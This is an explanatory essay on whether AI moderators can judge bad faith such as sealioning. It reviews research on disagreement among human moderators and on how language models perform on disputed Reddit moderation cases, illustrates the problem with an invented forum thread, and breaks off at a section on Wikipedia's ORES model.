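# Delegating judgments of bad faith to AI moderators

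## What does a moderator decide when calling someone bad-faith?

Content moderators decide which posts and users may stay on an online service, and on what terms. Many of these decisions depend on something a moderator can point to, such as a slur, a threat or a link to a scam, but others depend on whether a person is sincere. People take part in bad faith when they have a hidden aim at odds with their stated one, as when they ask questions with no interest in the answers. Forums ban this under names such as trolling, baiting and derailing. To enforce the ban, a moderator has to work out what someone was trying to do from what that person typed.

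### How moderation works

A case starts when another user reports a post or software flags it. A moderator then decides whether the post violates the service's written policy. If it does, the sanction can range from a warning or the removal of the post to a permanent ban. Many services also let the user appeal, ideally to someone who had no part in the original decision.

On Reddit and many hobby forums, moderators are volunteers from the community. Large companies also pay moderators, who often have no connection to the community and follow detailed instructions. Both kinds of moderator use software such as keyword filters, which remove or hold any post containing a listed word or link, whatever the context. More recently, services have started using language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can read a written policy and a conversation and return a decision with reasons.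 A model that makes or recommends moderation decisions is called an AI moderator, and large companies, including Meta, are moving work to them.

Keyword filters do little against bad faith, because an insincere question can consist entirely of polite, ordinary words. A language model can at least process a whole exchange, so a company could now automate a judgment that until recently only people could attempt.

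### Rules, standards and discretion

*Searching for Safety Online* (Herring, Job-Sluder and colleagues, 2002) describes a case on a web forum sponsored by a US feminist magazine. In February 2000 a man the paper calls Kent joined the forum, described himself as openly hostile to feminism and predicted that he would eventually be removed. He attacked members in dozens of posts. He also wrote long, reasonable-sounding appeals, demanding proof that he was wrong and asking exactly which standards he was supposed to meet. He said he would stop or leave if somebody told him, and carry on if nobody did. The disruption lasted almost eight weeks. Members agreed unanimously that Kent was a problem but never agreed on what to do about him, although they wrote more than 80 posts on the subject in one eight-day stretch. The administrators eventually adopted a new participation policy and banned him under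 it.

Herring and colleagues concede that Kent does not precisely fit the model of the disingenuous troll. He was open about his opinion of feminism, but they judged his professed interest in discussing it insincere. The distinction matters for moderators because a person can hold a hostile view and argue for it in good faith.

Kent was asking the forum for a rule. A rule such as "no links" settles most of its application in advance, while a standard such as "no bad faith" leaves its application to judgment. Communities that deal with people like Kent tend to keep standards because the kind of rule he wanted is easy to evade and also catches innocent people. Suppose a forum allows each member three questions a day to any other member. Someone who wants to wear a person down can stay within the rule by asking three questions before midnight and three more after, or by bringing a friend to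 ask more. A confused newcomer who needs a fourth clarification will break it without meaning any harm.

The same difficulty arises when moderators explain their decisions. *The Challenge In Content Moderation And Politics*, a commentary on the technology policy site Techdirt, accepts that people are frustrated when they don't know which rule they broke. But it argues that bad-faith users don't want to improve and will use the explanation to avoid getting caught next time. One reader added that vague rules protect a site against "rules lawyering", the search for loopholes in precise ones. Another disagreed, writing that a law that stops working once people know about it is a bad law, and that vagueness mostly serves those who want an excuse to punish.

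Both readers are describing discretion, the freedom to choose between decisions that the written policy permits. Discretion lets a moderator act against the person who stops at three questions every night, but also remove someone the moderator merely finds tiresome or disagrees with. The written policy supports both decisions equally well.

In practice, communities mix rules and standards. *The View from the Other Side* (Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman, 2017) describes a points system that the Reddit forum Kotaku in Action introduced in early 2017. The forum is for supporters of Gamergate, a movement whose members presented it as a campaign for ethics in games journalism and which became notorious for the harassment of women in the games industry. A post needed two points to stay up. Gaming or "nerd culture" earned two, censorship one and campus activities one, while a meme lost two. Almost anybody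 could work out that a meme about a game scored zero and would come down. But a text post could bypass the points if it made "a reasonable argument" for its own relevance, a standard that required judgment to apply.

Large platforms may not prohibit trolling at all. The Integrity Institute's *Trolling* entry, in a catalogue of online harms, lists it as "Allowed by Policy" and "Contextually Sensitive". This leaves much of the work to individual communities and any standards they have written.

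### Sealioning

One form of bad faith, "sealioning", takes its name from a strip that the cartoonist David Malki published in the webcomic *Wondermark* on 19 September 2014. In the strip, a woman tells a companion that she could do without sea lions. A sea lion appears and very politely asks her for evidence of anything bad that a sea lion has ever done to her. It follows the couple home and is still asking at bedtime and at breakfast, while pointing out that it has been polite and she has been rude. Readers soon began using "sealion" as a verb and applied it to the Gamergate supporters who were then confronting, in large numbers, anyone who criticised the movement.

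Sealioning now means persistent, outwardly polite demands for evidence or debate, made insincerely to wear a person down. The most influential account of it is Amy Johnson's essay *The Multiple Harms of Sea Lions*, written for a 2017 collection on harmful speech from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Johnson compared the practice to a denial-of-service attack, which sends a server so many requests that it can no longer respond to anyone. Each request may look like an ordinary visit, so examining them one at a time will not reveal the attack. Likewise, one polite question about sources is harmless, and the twentieth from the same person is a burden mostly because of the nineteen before it. But a server can also collapse under the same load from real visitors, so the burden on the person being questioned does not by itself show that the questions are insincere.

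A moderator can observe some components of sealioning more directly than others. Repetition is the easiest, since anyone who has the whole thread can count the questions. A moderator can also compare a question with an earlier reply to see whether it has been answered, but judging whether the reply was adequate may take some knowledge of the subject. Civility is easy to see but is weak evidence of bad faith, because sincere people are civil too. To identify feigned ignorance, a moderator has to infer that someone knows what they claim not to know. The moderator also has to infer any intent to exhaust the target.

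Researchers have used different working definitions of bad faith. For *In Bad Faith*, Chen, Leitch and colleagues (2026) needed coders to label replies to posts by news organisations and US government agencies, so they defined it largely by visible features: personal attacks, changes of subject, derogatory language and the dismissal of evidence. A respectful tone counts towards good faith. This definition suits a good deal of online abuse, but it would tend to miss sealioning, the persistent asking of polite but insincere questions, particularly because the coders judged each reply alongside only the post it answered and could not see repetition across a conversation. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of social media conversations that involve both people and a language model, relies more on intent. It instructs a model to label persistent questions as trolling only when they are disingenuous, repetitive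 and meant solely to exhaust the other party. This is closer to what people mean by the term, but insincerity and the intent to exhaust are facts about the asker's mind, and only repetition is a fact about the text.

In *Is this a bullshit question?*, Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025) distinguish sealioning from "just asking questions", though many people treat the terms as synonyms. Sealioning hijacks a conversation, typically by repetition, while "just asking questions" slips in an assumption, which may take only one question. Their example comes from a White House briefing in September 2024, where the press secretary said that political leaders should not attack vulnerable communities. She was thinking of Haitian immigrants in Ohio, who were the target of malicious rumours spread by politicians. A reporter asked whether there are any invulnerable communities. Robinson and colleagues think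 the reporter did not care about the answer. The question recast a claim that one group was in particular danger as the much weaker claim that some groups are vulnerable and others are not.

The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, argues that such questions carry presuppositions and so affirm things without stating them. It is replying to the common defence that a question asserts nothing and so can never be wrong. Robinson and colleagues add that the question form gives the speaker a "veneer of deniability". The speaker can always say they were only asking, whereas other people could hold them to a claim. This is the main practical obstacle for a moderator, because the tactic supplies an innocent explanation in advance, and that explanation is often true.

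Robinson and colleagues object to questioners who are indifferent to the answer and also try to obscure their real purpose. A question is not suspect merely because the asker isn't after information. Teachers quiz pupils on sums they can do themselves, and Socrates led people towards contradictions he had already seen. Robinson and colleagues fault neither, since both parties can recognise what the questioner is doing.

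### An invented thread

In an invented thread on a city's local forum, Ines writes that the new cycle lane has made Harbour Road safer. Colin politely asks what evidence there is, and Ines links to a council report with injury figures from before and after the change. Colin thanks her and asks whether injuries fell because fewer people were cycling. Ines answers that the report also includes the number of riders, which went up. Colin asks how the council counted them, and she replies that it used automatic counters, as the appendix explains. Colin says he is only trying to understand, and asks whether injuries really fell or people simply reported fewer of them. Ines says that the report has hospital figures as well, and that he would know this if he had opened it. Colin replies that he has been civil throughout and cannot see why a simple question should upset anybody, then asks whether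 the hospital figures cover Harbour Road in particular. Ines says she is finished with the conversation. Colin writes, "So there is no evidence for the road itself?" and Ines reports him for sealioning.

A moderator could easily read this as sealioning, since Colin behaves much like the sea lion in the comic. He makes six demands and concedes nothing. He could have settled at least two of his questions by opening the report. He meets every answer with another question, uses the remark about civility to make Ines's irritation the subject, and in his final message presents her departure as proof that she had no case.

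A moderator could about as easily read Colin as sincere. Only his last question repeats an earlier one. His questions are roughly what a careful reader would ask about any before-and-after comparison: where the figures come from, whether fewer people were exposed to the risk, how the council measured that, whether reporting habits changed, and whether the data match the place. Ines answered the first four but not the one about Harbour Road, which was the best.

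Both readings account for every word in the thread. To choose between them a moderator would want further facts.

| What to check | Would favour sealioning | Would favour sincere persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The council's report | It gives hospital figures for Harbour Road on its opening page | It gives hospital figures only for the whole city |
| Colin's earlier posts | He has put the same questions to other people who praised cycle lanes, and has had answers | He asks this sort of thing on every subject, and sometimes says that an answer changed his mind |
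| What Colin does next | He follows Ines to another thread and starts again | He leaves her alone and writes to the council |
| How Colin arrived | With several other new accounts, after someone elsewhere linked to Ines's post | He has belonged to the forum for years and lives near the road |
| What Colin writes elsewhere | He boasts about wearing Ines down | He tells a friend that he cannot make sense of the report |
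| Ines's earlier reports | She seldom reports anyone | She reports most people who disagree with her |

Almost none of this is in the thread, so a paid reviewer or an AI moderator who receives only the six exchanges won't know it. A volunteer who has known Colin for years may remember some of it. Some of the facts are on other services, where no moderator is likely to look.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that the best evidence of a genuine question is that the asker is willing to be surprised. In *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment* (2024), the philosopher Martha Claeys describes the mark of a sea lion as refusing to acknowledge clear information, then asking the same question or a nominally varied one. These tests are useful because they replace a question about the asker's mind with one about conduct over time. However, they do not settle Colin's case. He never says that an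 answer satisfied him, but he drops each point once Ines has dealt with it, which is how many people on forums acknowledge an answer. Robinson and colleagues write that two reasonable people could share the same account of insincere questions and still disagree about a particular one. A case is contested when competent, informed moderators reach different decisions on it, and Colin's probably is.

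### The dispute over the label

Defenders of the word "sealioning" say it names a real burden that is hard to describe without it. Claeys describes the target as caught in a double bind. If the target answers, the questions take time and energy she wanted for something else, and she may eventually contradict herself or lose her temper. If she declines, onlookers conclude that she has no answer. The sea lion can count either outcome as a success. Claeys argues that the practice most harms people whom others already tend to disbelieve, because the same request for proof does more damage to a speaker who starts with less credibility. Having a word for the tactic lets a target, or preferably a bystander, point it out.

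Claeys argues that sealioning does not require ill will. In 2020 a Flemish talk show host repeatedly asked the Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright Sachli Gholamalizad whether the racism she had experienced was real. The host was friendly, seemed eager to learn and thanked her. Claeys still calls the interview sealioning and harassment, arguing that conduct can be harassment because of its effect as well as its purpose, and that someone preparing such an interview should have known better. Claeys would not have called it sealioning if the host had asked once, listened and moved on.

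If that is right, a moderator could look at effects instead of guessing about intentions. But effects alone aren't enough, because sincere questions can exhaust people too. Claeys therefore distinguishes the culpable host from an honest inquirer by what each could reasonably be expected to know. A moderator applying this standard would have to judge how ignorant Colin is entitled to be about traffic statistics, which is no easier than judging whether he is sincere.

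The case against the label "sealioning" rests largely on the difficulty of proving bad faith. The journalist Jesse Singal points out in *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right* that the label is an accusation of bad faith, and that nobody can look inside another person's head. In Singal's experience, people use it mainly to avoid defending what they have said. They want the reach of a public statement but only the agreeable responses. Singal also partly sides with the sea lion in the comic. The woman has said she could do without sea lions, so asking for her reasons seems fair, though following her indoors does not.

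Some people accused of "sealioning" make a similar complaint. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 13 users of Kotaku in Action, and participants said that opponents called sincere disagreement harassment and used the word "sealioning" to silence legitimate requests for proof. The interviewees had volunteered, and the researchers considered them to be among the more moderate members and on their best behaviour, so their account shows how the accusation felt to them but not how often it was unjust.

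In Wondermark's *2014 Errata*, Malki answered criticism of the strip by saying that the sea lion stands for people who choose to behave in a certain way, so objecting to sea lions is not like being prejudiced against a race or a species. Several commenters still sympathised with the sea lion when the linguistics blog Language Log discussed the word in March 2026, in *TIL* (2026). One remarked that the strip does not quite illustrate the behaviour named after it, because this sea lion has a real grievance. Readers have disagreed for more than a decade about who was in the wrong, even though the strip's few panels show every relevant event.

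Claeys reasons from chosen cases and Singal from personal experience, and neither offers a count. One can accept most of what both say, since some people do use questions to wear others down, and some do accuse others of sealioning to escape a fair question. A report of sealioning is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the reporter's confidence adds little to it. Coles studied how forum users use the word "troll" and found that posters describe trolls as easy to identify, although their own discussions show that identifying one is not straightforward and that the word has no fixed meaning.

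### The presumption of good faith and the two errors

Many communities respond to this uncertainty by presuming good faith, which means treating a person as sincere until there is a concrete reason not to. Colin therefore does not have to prove that he wants to know about Harbour Road, and anyone who wants to sanction him needs evidence beyond annoyance, such as the boast on another site or the identical questions in five other threads.

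A presumption of good faith puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges bad faith, and it can be sensible even where most people are insincere. Human coders working with Chen and colleagues labelled 68.3% of 397 replies to popular posts by news organisations and government agencies as bad faith. By that coding, a moderator who presumed good faith without looking further would misjudge about two-thirds of the replies. But the figure comes from unusually busy posts, and it is not a concrete reason to think that any particular person is lying.

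A moderator can mistakenly punish a sincere person, as when a forum bans Colin for asking a question he wanted answered. A moderator can also fail to protect a target, as when Colin is provoking Ines for fun and the forum tells her to be patient. Given the same evidence, requiring stronger proof makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Only better evidence reduces both, and in these cases it is slow to collect.

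Techdirt's commentary acknowledges that it is often difficult to tell a bad-faith user from one who is "massively ignorant or confused", and that dismissing the confused as trolls does harm. It still holds that at some point people have to stop debating those who did not come to be convinced. The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves the moderator to decide when that point has arrived, which is the hard part.

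Wrongful bans are also easier to notice than wrongful failures to act. If the forum bans Colin wrongly, he can appeal, complain elsewhere and show people the thread. If it wrongly leaves him alone, Ines may post less, and the forum's records won't show why. A service that learns about its mistakes mainly from appeals will hear much more about sincere people it has punished than about targets it has failed to protect.

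A moderator does not always have to rule on sincerity and choose between these risks. The forum could tell Colin to stop replying to Ines because, as the thread shows, she has said she is finished and he has continued. This fits Malki's later explanation that the strip targeted the idea that any patient stranger is entitled to as much of a person's attention as the stranger wants, an objection that also applies to sincere strangers. But this approach has the drawback that worries Singal, since Ines could go on making public claims about the cycle lane and Colin, who may have been right about the hospital figures, could no longer ask her about those claims.

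## How often do human moderators disagree about these cases?

Researchers measure disagreement between moderators either by searching a forum's records for decisions that one moderator made and another reversed, or by asking two moderators to judge the same comment separately. The records cover millions of real decisions, but they miss cases where a second moderator would have disagreed had they seen the comment. Separate judgments capture those cases, though the studies that use them are much smaller.

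### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits (Reddit forums). The subreddits had volunteered for a scheme that publishes their moderators' actions. The researchers kept only approvals and removals, which came to 4,272,178 actions on about 3.7 million comments. Humans took 55.9% of these actions and automated accounts took the rest. The researchers ended the data on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to avoid any effect of language models on moderation. The automated accounts are therefore older tools, such as AutoModerator, which runs a community's keyword filters.

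In this study, a case is a comment together with every decision on it. A case counts as disputed if at least two moderators took contrasting actions. In the paper's example, a keyword filter removes a comment, one moderator restores it and another removes it again. A moderator reversing their own decision does not count as a dispute. The definition treats automated accounts as moderators, so a case is also disputed when a person overrules a filter.

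In Alipour and colleagues' data, at most about one in thirteen moderated comments was disputed. They report that one in seven moderation cases is disputed, but that figure is based on the 13.54% of actions (578,251 of 4,272,178) that belonged to disputed cases. Since a disputed case contains at least two actions, those actions came from at most about 289,000 cases, or just under 8% of the 3.7 million comments.

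Most of these disputes were between a person and a piece of software. The paper's percentages have several different denominators, which are easy to confuse:

| Figure | Denominator | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 13.54% | All logged approvals and removals | Actions that belong to disputed cases |
| 87.00% | Disputed cases | An automated account acted first and a person acted last |
| 7.79% | Disputed cases | A person acted first and a person acted last |
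| 93.46% | Cases that ran from an automated account to a person | A human approval came directly after an automated removal |
| 95.49% | First actions by automated accounts in disputes | Removals |
| 68.67% | First actions by people in disputes | Approvals |

If there were at most 289,000 disputes, and people both opened and closed 7.79% of them, then people disputed at most about 22,500 comments among themselves, or roughly 0.6% of the comments in the logs.

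Alipour and colleagues write that 53.86% of disputed cases involve only human moderators, which is impossible if an automated account acted first in more than 90% of them. The figures would agree if 53.86% were instead the share of actions in those disputes that humans took, since the typical dispute consists of one automated removal and one human approval.

The log misses some disagreements, so it doesn't show that human moderators agree 99.4% of the time. It records a disagreement only when a second person looks at the comment and cares enough to overrule a colleague, and busy volunteers will often do neither. On the other hand, these 24 communities probably have more open disputes than most. Many are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, and the study included only communities with at least 250 disputed cases ending in approval and 250 ending in removal.

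### What the moderators disputed

Moderators and filters left an interpretable reason for only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments. Alipour and colleagues sorted these reasons by type of rule and excluded comments logged only because their whole thread was under review. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the remaining disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. Brigading, in which members of one forum go to another as a group to disrupt or sway its discussions, made up 8% of the disputed cases and was also over-represented among them. Spam, links and formatting were more common among the undisputed cases.

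These percentages mean that the odds of a dispute were about twice as high for trolling cases as for the whole set, not that moderators disputed 10% of trolling cases. If moderators disputed 8% of all these cases, for example, they would have disputed about 15% of the trolling cases.

The excess is consistent with moderators disagreeing more when a decision depends on intent, but some of it may come from crude software. AutoModerator removed a remark about body fat because the writer used the jokey word "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms. It removed another comment because "entrenched" contains "tren", a string in a filter for transgender topics. A moderator who restores such a comment is correcting the filter's mistake, not disagreeing with anyone about the writer's sincerity. Alipour and colleagues do not separate the trolling disputes that began with a filter from those that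 began with a person, so we cannot tell from the logs how much of the excess is disagreement about motives.

When two human moderators contradicted each other, the one who reversed the decision had usually been a moderator for longer. Across 11,587 such pairs, the average gap was 51 days (95% confidence interval 37 to 65). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as a "hierarchy of competence", in which experts correct less experienced peers. Deference would produce the same pattern, because new volunteers may hesitate to overrule senior ones even when the senior ones are wrong. The gap is also small for a group whose known joining dates span more than a decade, and the researchers could find dates for only 465 of the 783 human moderators.

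### A test of language models on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the final decision. They took 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. They gave six models the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, but not the surrounding conversation, and asked them to answer "approve" or "remove".

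The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals. For removals, precision is the share of the model's removals that match the log, and recall is the share of the log's removals that the model also removed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. On a balanced sample, a model that removed everything would score 0.33, and one that chose by coin toss would score about 0.50.

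Llama 70B, the best model overall, scored about 0.61 on cases that humans had decided without dispute and 0.51 on disputes among humans. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.59 and 0.42. The models were close to guessing, or worse, on human disputes, and not much better than guessing on undisputed cases. Llama 70B scored 0.59 when a human had disagreed with an automated account, which suggests that it could detect many of the mistakes that filters make.

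To find out whether the disputed cases were harder in themselves, the researchers trained a smaller language model, RoBERTa-large, to predict decisions from the comment's text. They then calculated a quantity called pointwise V-information, or PVI, for each case:

PVI = log₂ p(decision | text) − log₂ p(decision)

The first term uses the probability that the trained model gives to the actual decision after processing the comment. The second uses the probability it would give without the comment, which is 0.5 in a balanced sample. If the comment raises the probability of the actual decision from 0.5 to 0.9, PVI is about 0.85. If the comment lowers it to 0.1, PVI is about −2.3. A negative value means that the comment made the model less likely to predict the actual decision.

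Disputes among humans had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions at almost every point of the distribution. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these cases are intrinsically difficult and that more capable models may still not be enough. They recommend sending such cases to several moderators or to experienced ones. The recommendation is reasonable, but the test does not establish that more capable models would be insufficient.

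The study's main problem is that it treats whichever moderator acted last as correct. Suppose two competent moderators disagree about Colin, and the one who would ban him reviews the case second. A model that sides with the first moderator is marked wrong, but would have been marked right if they had reviewed the case in the opposite order. Better judgment wouldn't help a model predict that order. A human moderator new to the case might score no better, but the study didn't test this. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, make a related objection to scoring models by their agreement with past decisions in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026). They argue that a policy often permits more than one decision, so a model that disagrees with a past decision isn't necessarily wrong.

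PVI also measures only what one model can extract from the comment itself. One comment in the sample says roughly that the writer had doubts at first but that something turned out to be a good experiment. A moderator removed it, and its PVI was −2.887, meaning the trained model gave removal a probability of about 7%. Nothing in the comment explains the removal. The reason may have been in the thread or the writer's history, and a moderator who had seen those might have found the decision easy.

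Automated decisions that nobody disputed also had low PVI, which supports this reading, and Llama 70B scored only 0.51 on them. A filter that holds every comment from a new account is easy to apply, but its decisions can't be predicted from the wording of the comments. Alipour and colleagues tried to exclude rules of that kind and acknowledge that some cases may remain. Whatever the explanation, a case can have low PVI without anyone having found it hard.

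The paper's claim that subtle trolling is a blind spot for language models is even weaker. It rests on a statistical analysis of when Llama 70B matched the moderators. Whether a comment was borderline or low-effort had no clear effect on the chance of a match, so the analysis doesn't show that the model did worse on such comments. The estimated chance of a match did vary by community, from about 46% to 60% across typical subreddits.

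Stronger models than the six in the test are now available, and a system's performance may also depend on what it receives besides the comment and the rules. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, on material that included pairs of Reddit comments, only one of which broke a rule. Adding similar past decisions generally helped Jev, perhaps because they reflect local practice that the written rules leave out, but it helped Laya less consistently. These were not specifically disputed cases, so it is unclear how much past decisions would help with those.

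### Separate judgments of the same comment

Sincerity matters more on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView than on most forums, because its members post opinions and invite others to change them. *Venire* (2024) explains that a post may express a controversial or offensive view as long as the poster is open to changing their mind. Moderators therefore have to judge whether the poster is open to doing so.

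However, commenters may not accuse a poster of being unwilling to change their view, or accuse anyone of arguing in bad faith. Under the rule, a commenter who suspects either should ask clarifying questions and, if the behaviour continues, message the moderators. Ines could therefore report Colin but not call him a sea lion in the thread.

*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 798 of the forum's users. The ban on accusations of bad faith was the least popular of the forum's five rules for comments, with average support of 3.5 out of 5, while the others scored at least 4.1. One moderator told the researchers that the forum had adopted the ban "precisely because so many users disagreed" that such accusations are inherently rude.

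Users supported the rules more than they supported the moderators' decisions. For reported comments, the correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. Users also disagreed with each other. Before the survey showed them the rules, pairs of users judged 229 comments that someone had reported as accusations of bad faith. In 107 pairs neither user would have removed the comment, in 22 both would have, and in 65 one would have removed it and the other would have left it up. In the rest, at least one user was unsure.

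The researchers also ran a pilot with four of the forum's 19 moderators. Two moderators judged each of 134 comments, usually ones neither had handled before. They disagreed with each other on 14% of the comments according to the paper's results section, or 16% according to its discussion. Their answers differed from the forum's original decision 26% of the time. Users who judged the same comments disagreed with each other more often (28%), but with the original decision only slightly more often (30%).

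The 14% disagreement rate is far above the 0.6% of comments with an open dispute between people in the logs, but the samples are very different. Koshy and colleagues deliberately included many comments that users had reported or moderators had removed, and the pilot was small. It also covered the five rules for comments, which deal with things like rudeness and relevance, but not the rule that posters must be open to persuasion. Even the ban on accusations of bad faith depends on words a moderator can see, so disagreement about whether a poster is really open to persuasion could be higher.

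*Modeling Trolling in Social Media Conversations* (2016), however, reports agreement that is high for a judgment about intent. Two annotators labelled 100 snippets of Reddit conversation, each containing a suspected trolling attempt, the comment before it and all the direct replies. Their agreement on whether the person intended to troll was 0.788 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

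The annotators had some help, though. The researchers found the conversations by searching for "troll", so many snippets probably included someone's opinion on whether the comment was trolling, and the replies showed how other people had taken it. The two annotators were also applying a shared scheme for research and did not have to sanction anyone. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume intent is always a matter of opinion. Many trolls are obvious, and two careful people who can see the surrounding conversation can often recognise the same ones.

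Professional moderators seem to treat obvious and doubtful cases differently. *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation*, by Stockinger, Schäfer and Lecheler, is based on interviews with 18 of them. The moderators deleted clear violations but engaged with the commenters in less clear cases. They also thought that technology could not handle comments that depend heavily on context, though the study first appeared online in August 2023, so this view predates current language models. The interviews did not measure how often moderators disagree, but they suggest that a log of approvals and removals misses part of the work. A moderator who is unsure about a commenter may ask what he is after, and the log will not record that doubt as a reversed decision.

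### How well people judge sincerity

Moderators who agree may still be wrong, and psychologists have found that people are poor at telling when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. A moderator with the same success rates who judged 100 sincere and 100 insincere people would wrongly accuse 39 of the sincere people and clear 53 of the insincere ones.

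Moderators may do better than this. They can take their time and look up what a person wrote last month, whereas the judges had only what was in front of them. If Colin has put the same question to five other people and ignored every answer, that is better evidence than a tone of voice. Bad faith also includes more than lying, since someone can wear a person down with questions without saying anything false. Forum moderators can neither see nor hear the person they are judging. The missing face may matter less than the missing voice, because in *Accuracy of deception judgments* people were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see.

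The warning against judging by manner carries over best. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) drew on 153 samples and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). If moderators make the same association, a confused newcomer who writes badly will look less sincere than a practised troll. Moderators could all agree about the newcomer and be wrong, because people who rely on the same misleading sign tend to reach the same answer.

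Political allegiance is more likely to divide moderators. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges report five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Each side believed that love motivated its own group more than hate did, and that hate motivated its rivals. People may also expect bad motives from strangers. In the first experiment of *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 participants read fictional stories about characters with several motives and tended to expect the characters to act on the worst one.

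Neither study involved moderation. Waytz and colleagues asked about whole groups in serious conflicts, not about one stranger's question about a cycle lane. In the fictional stories, participants were told the motives and predicted the action, whereas a moderator sees the action and has to infer the motive. The findings are most relevant to forums where people argue across party lines, including many of the 24 communities in *The Gray Area*. There, two moderators with different politics could read the same polite question and honestly disagree about the motive behind it. An all-conservative or all-progressive team might have fewer disputes but make more mistakes about its opponents.

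### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two moderators reach different decisions about Colin. One may have skimmed the thread carelessly and missed that his questions were different from each other. One may have context the other lacks, such as knowing that he has asked other people the same things. They may have the same facts but disagree about how much persistence amounts to bad faith, because the standard is unclear. Or they may agree that the evidence is uncertain but have different values, and so disagree about whether it is worse to silence a sincere man or to leave Ines unprotected. A moderation log records all four kinds of disagreement as reversals.

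Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to reduce. A forum can detect it by giving moderators a case they decided weeks earlier and checking whether they reach the same decision. Training, a lighter workload and a second look before a ban all help. It may be possible to reduce some partisan suspicion too. According to Boston College's *BC psychologist points to motive attribution as prime factor*, the bias that Waytz and colleagues found shrinks when people have a financial incentive to be accurate. This suggests that people can judge opponents more fairly when they have a reason to try.

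When context is missing, moderators need information more than training. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, reviews earlier research showing that intent is hard to infer from a short text and that annotators label hate speech more consistently when they can see the surrounding conversation. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) also found more agreement about whole sections of a thread, with scores of 0.63 for experts and 0.54 for crowd workers, than about single comments. Part of this improvement may come from asking an easier question, because two people can agree that a thread contains an attack while disagreeing about which comment it is.

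More context will not remove every dispute. The moderators in the r/ChangeMyView pilot had each comment, the one it replied to and the original post, and they seldom asked for anything else, yet they still disagreed on about one comment in seven. Moderators also cannot learn some of the useful facts about Colin, so the forum has to decide how to act without those facts.

O'Herlihy and Català tested whether clearer guidance makes moderation decisions less ambiguous, using 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum. They gave a language model each decision with three versions of the rules and had it check whether the rules could also have supported the opposite decision. With only the rules' titles, the model classified 18.2% of the decisions as ambiguous. Adding short descriptions and examples produced most of the improvement, cutting this to 8.8%, while the full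 text, with exceptions and worked cases, cut it to 7.4%.

A model judged the ambiguity, so the result does not show that disagreement among human moderators would fall by the same amount. A rule such as r/AskReddit's ban on seeking professional advice is also easier to spell out than a standard of sincerity. Still, a forum could specify that repeating a question after a full answer counts against someone, and that asking a new one does not. Its moderators could discuss old cases until they apply the rule in the same way, much as Wikipedia editors discussed their labels in the Wikibench project. But a precise rule would also help people like Kent, so a forum may choose to accept some ambiguity.

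People can disagree about how to apply even a detailed policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and sometimes reached different decisions. When people judged which decision was better, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.27. The study does not establish whether these people read the policy differently or wanted different things from it.

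Differing values are the hardest cause of disagreement to deal with. Barnoy compared how 863 registered users, the platform's AI system and its professional moderators judged the same real comments from a US publisher's website. The comments involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks and similar problems, not bad faith. Users would have published about two-thirds of them, and their decisions were closer to the AI system's than to the professionals'. Those who favoured publication often said that the comment wasn't bad enough to block, or appealed to free speech. They had not necessarily misunderstood the comment, but they set a different limit on what to block, so showing them more of the thread may not change their decision.

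Training can get moderators to apply a limit they dislike. A moderator on r/ChangeMyView who doesn't find accusations of bad faith rude can still remove them because the forum has banned them. Such training makes decisions more consistent without changing anyone's values, but it only works after someone with the authority to choose between the competing risks has done so.

To find out why its moderators disagree, a forum could have two of them judge the same disputed cases as they first saw them, again after an interval, then with the fullest available history, and finally with worked examples of the standard. If they still disagree at the end, the dispute is probably about values or about a fact that nobody can obtain, and further training is unlikely to settle it. A model's confidence can't replace this test, because *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that it can be highest where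 people disagree most.

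## What happened when Wikipedia trained a model to judge good faith?

By the end of 2015, years before language models could apply a written policy, Wikipedia had a model that estimated whether editors were acting in good faith. The model was part of ORES, a service that scores edits. At the launch, The Register (2015) reported that ORES supported 14 languages and predicted whether an edit was damaging, whether it was made in good faith, and whether somebody would revert (undo) it. The "goodfaith" model still runs, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has stopped improving it and recommends a model that predicts only reverts.

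ORES scored changes to articles rather than arguments between people. The bad faith it dealt with was mostly vandalism, such as an insult pasted into a biography, which is easier to recognise than sealioning. Even so, the model performed poorly on the edits its developers most wanted to find, and the developers' public discussions help explain why.

### Why ORES scored intent separately from damage

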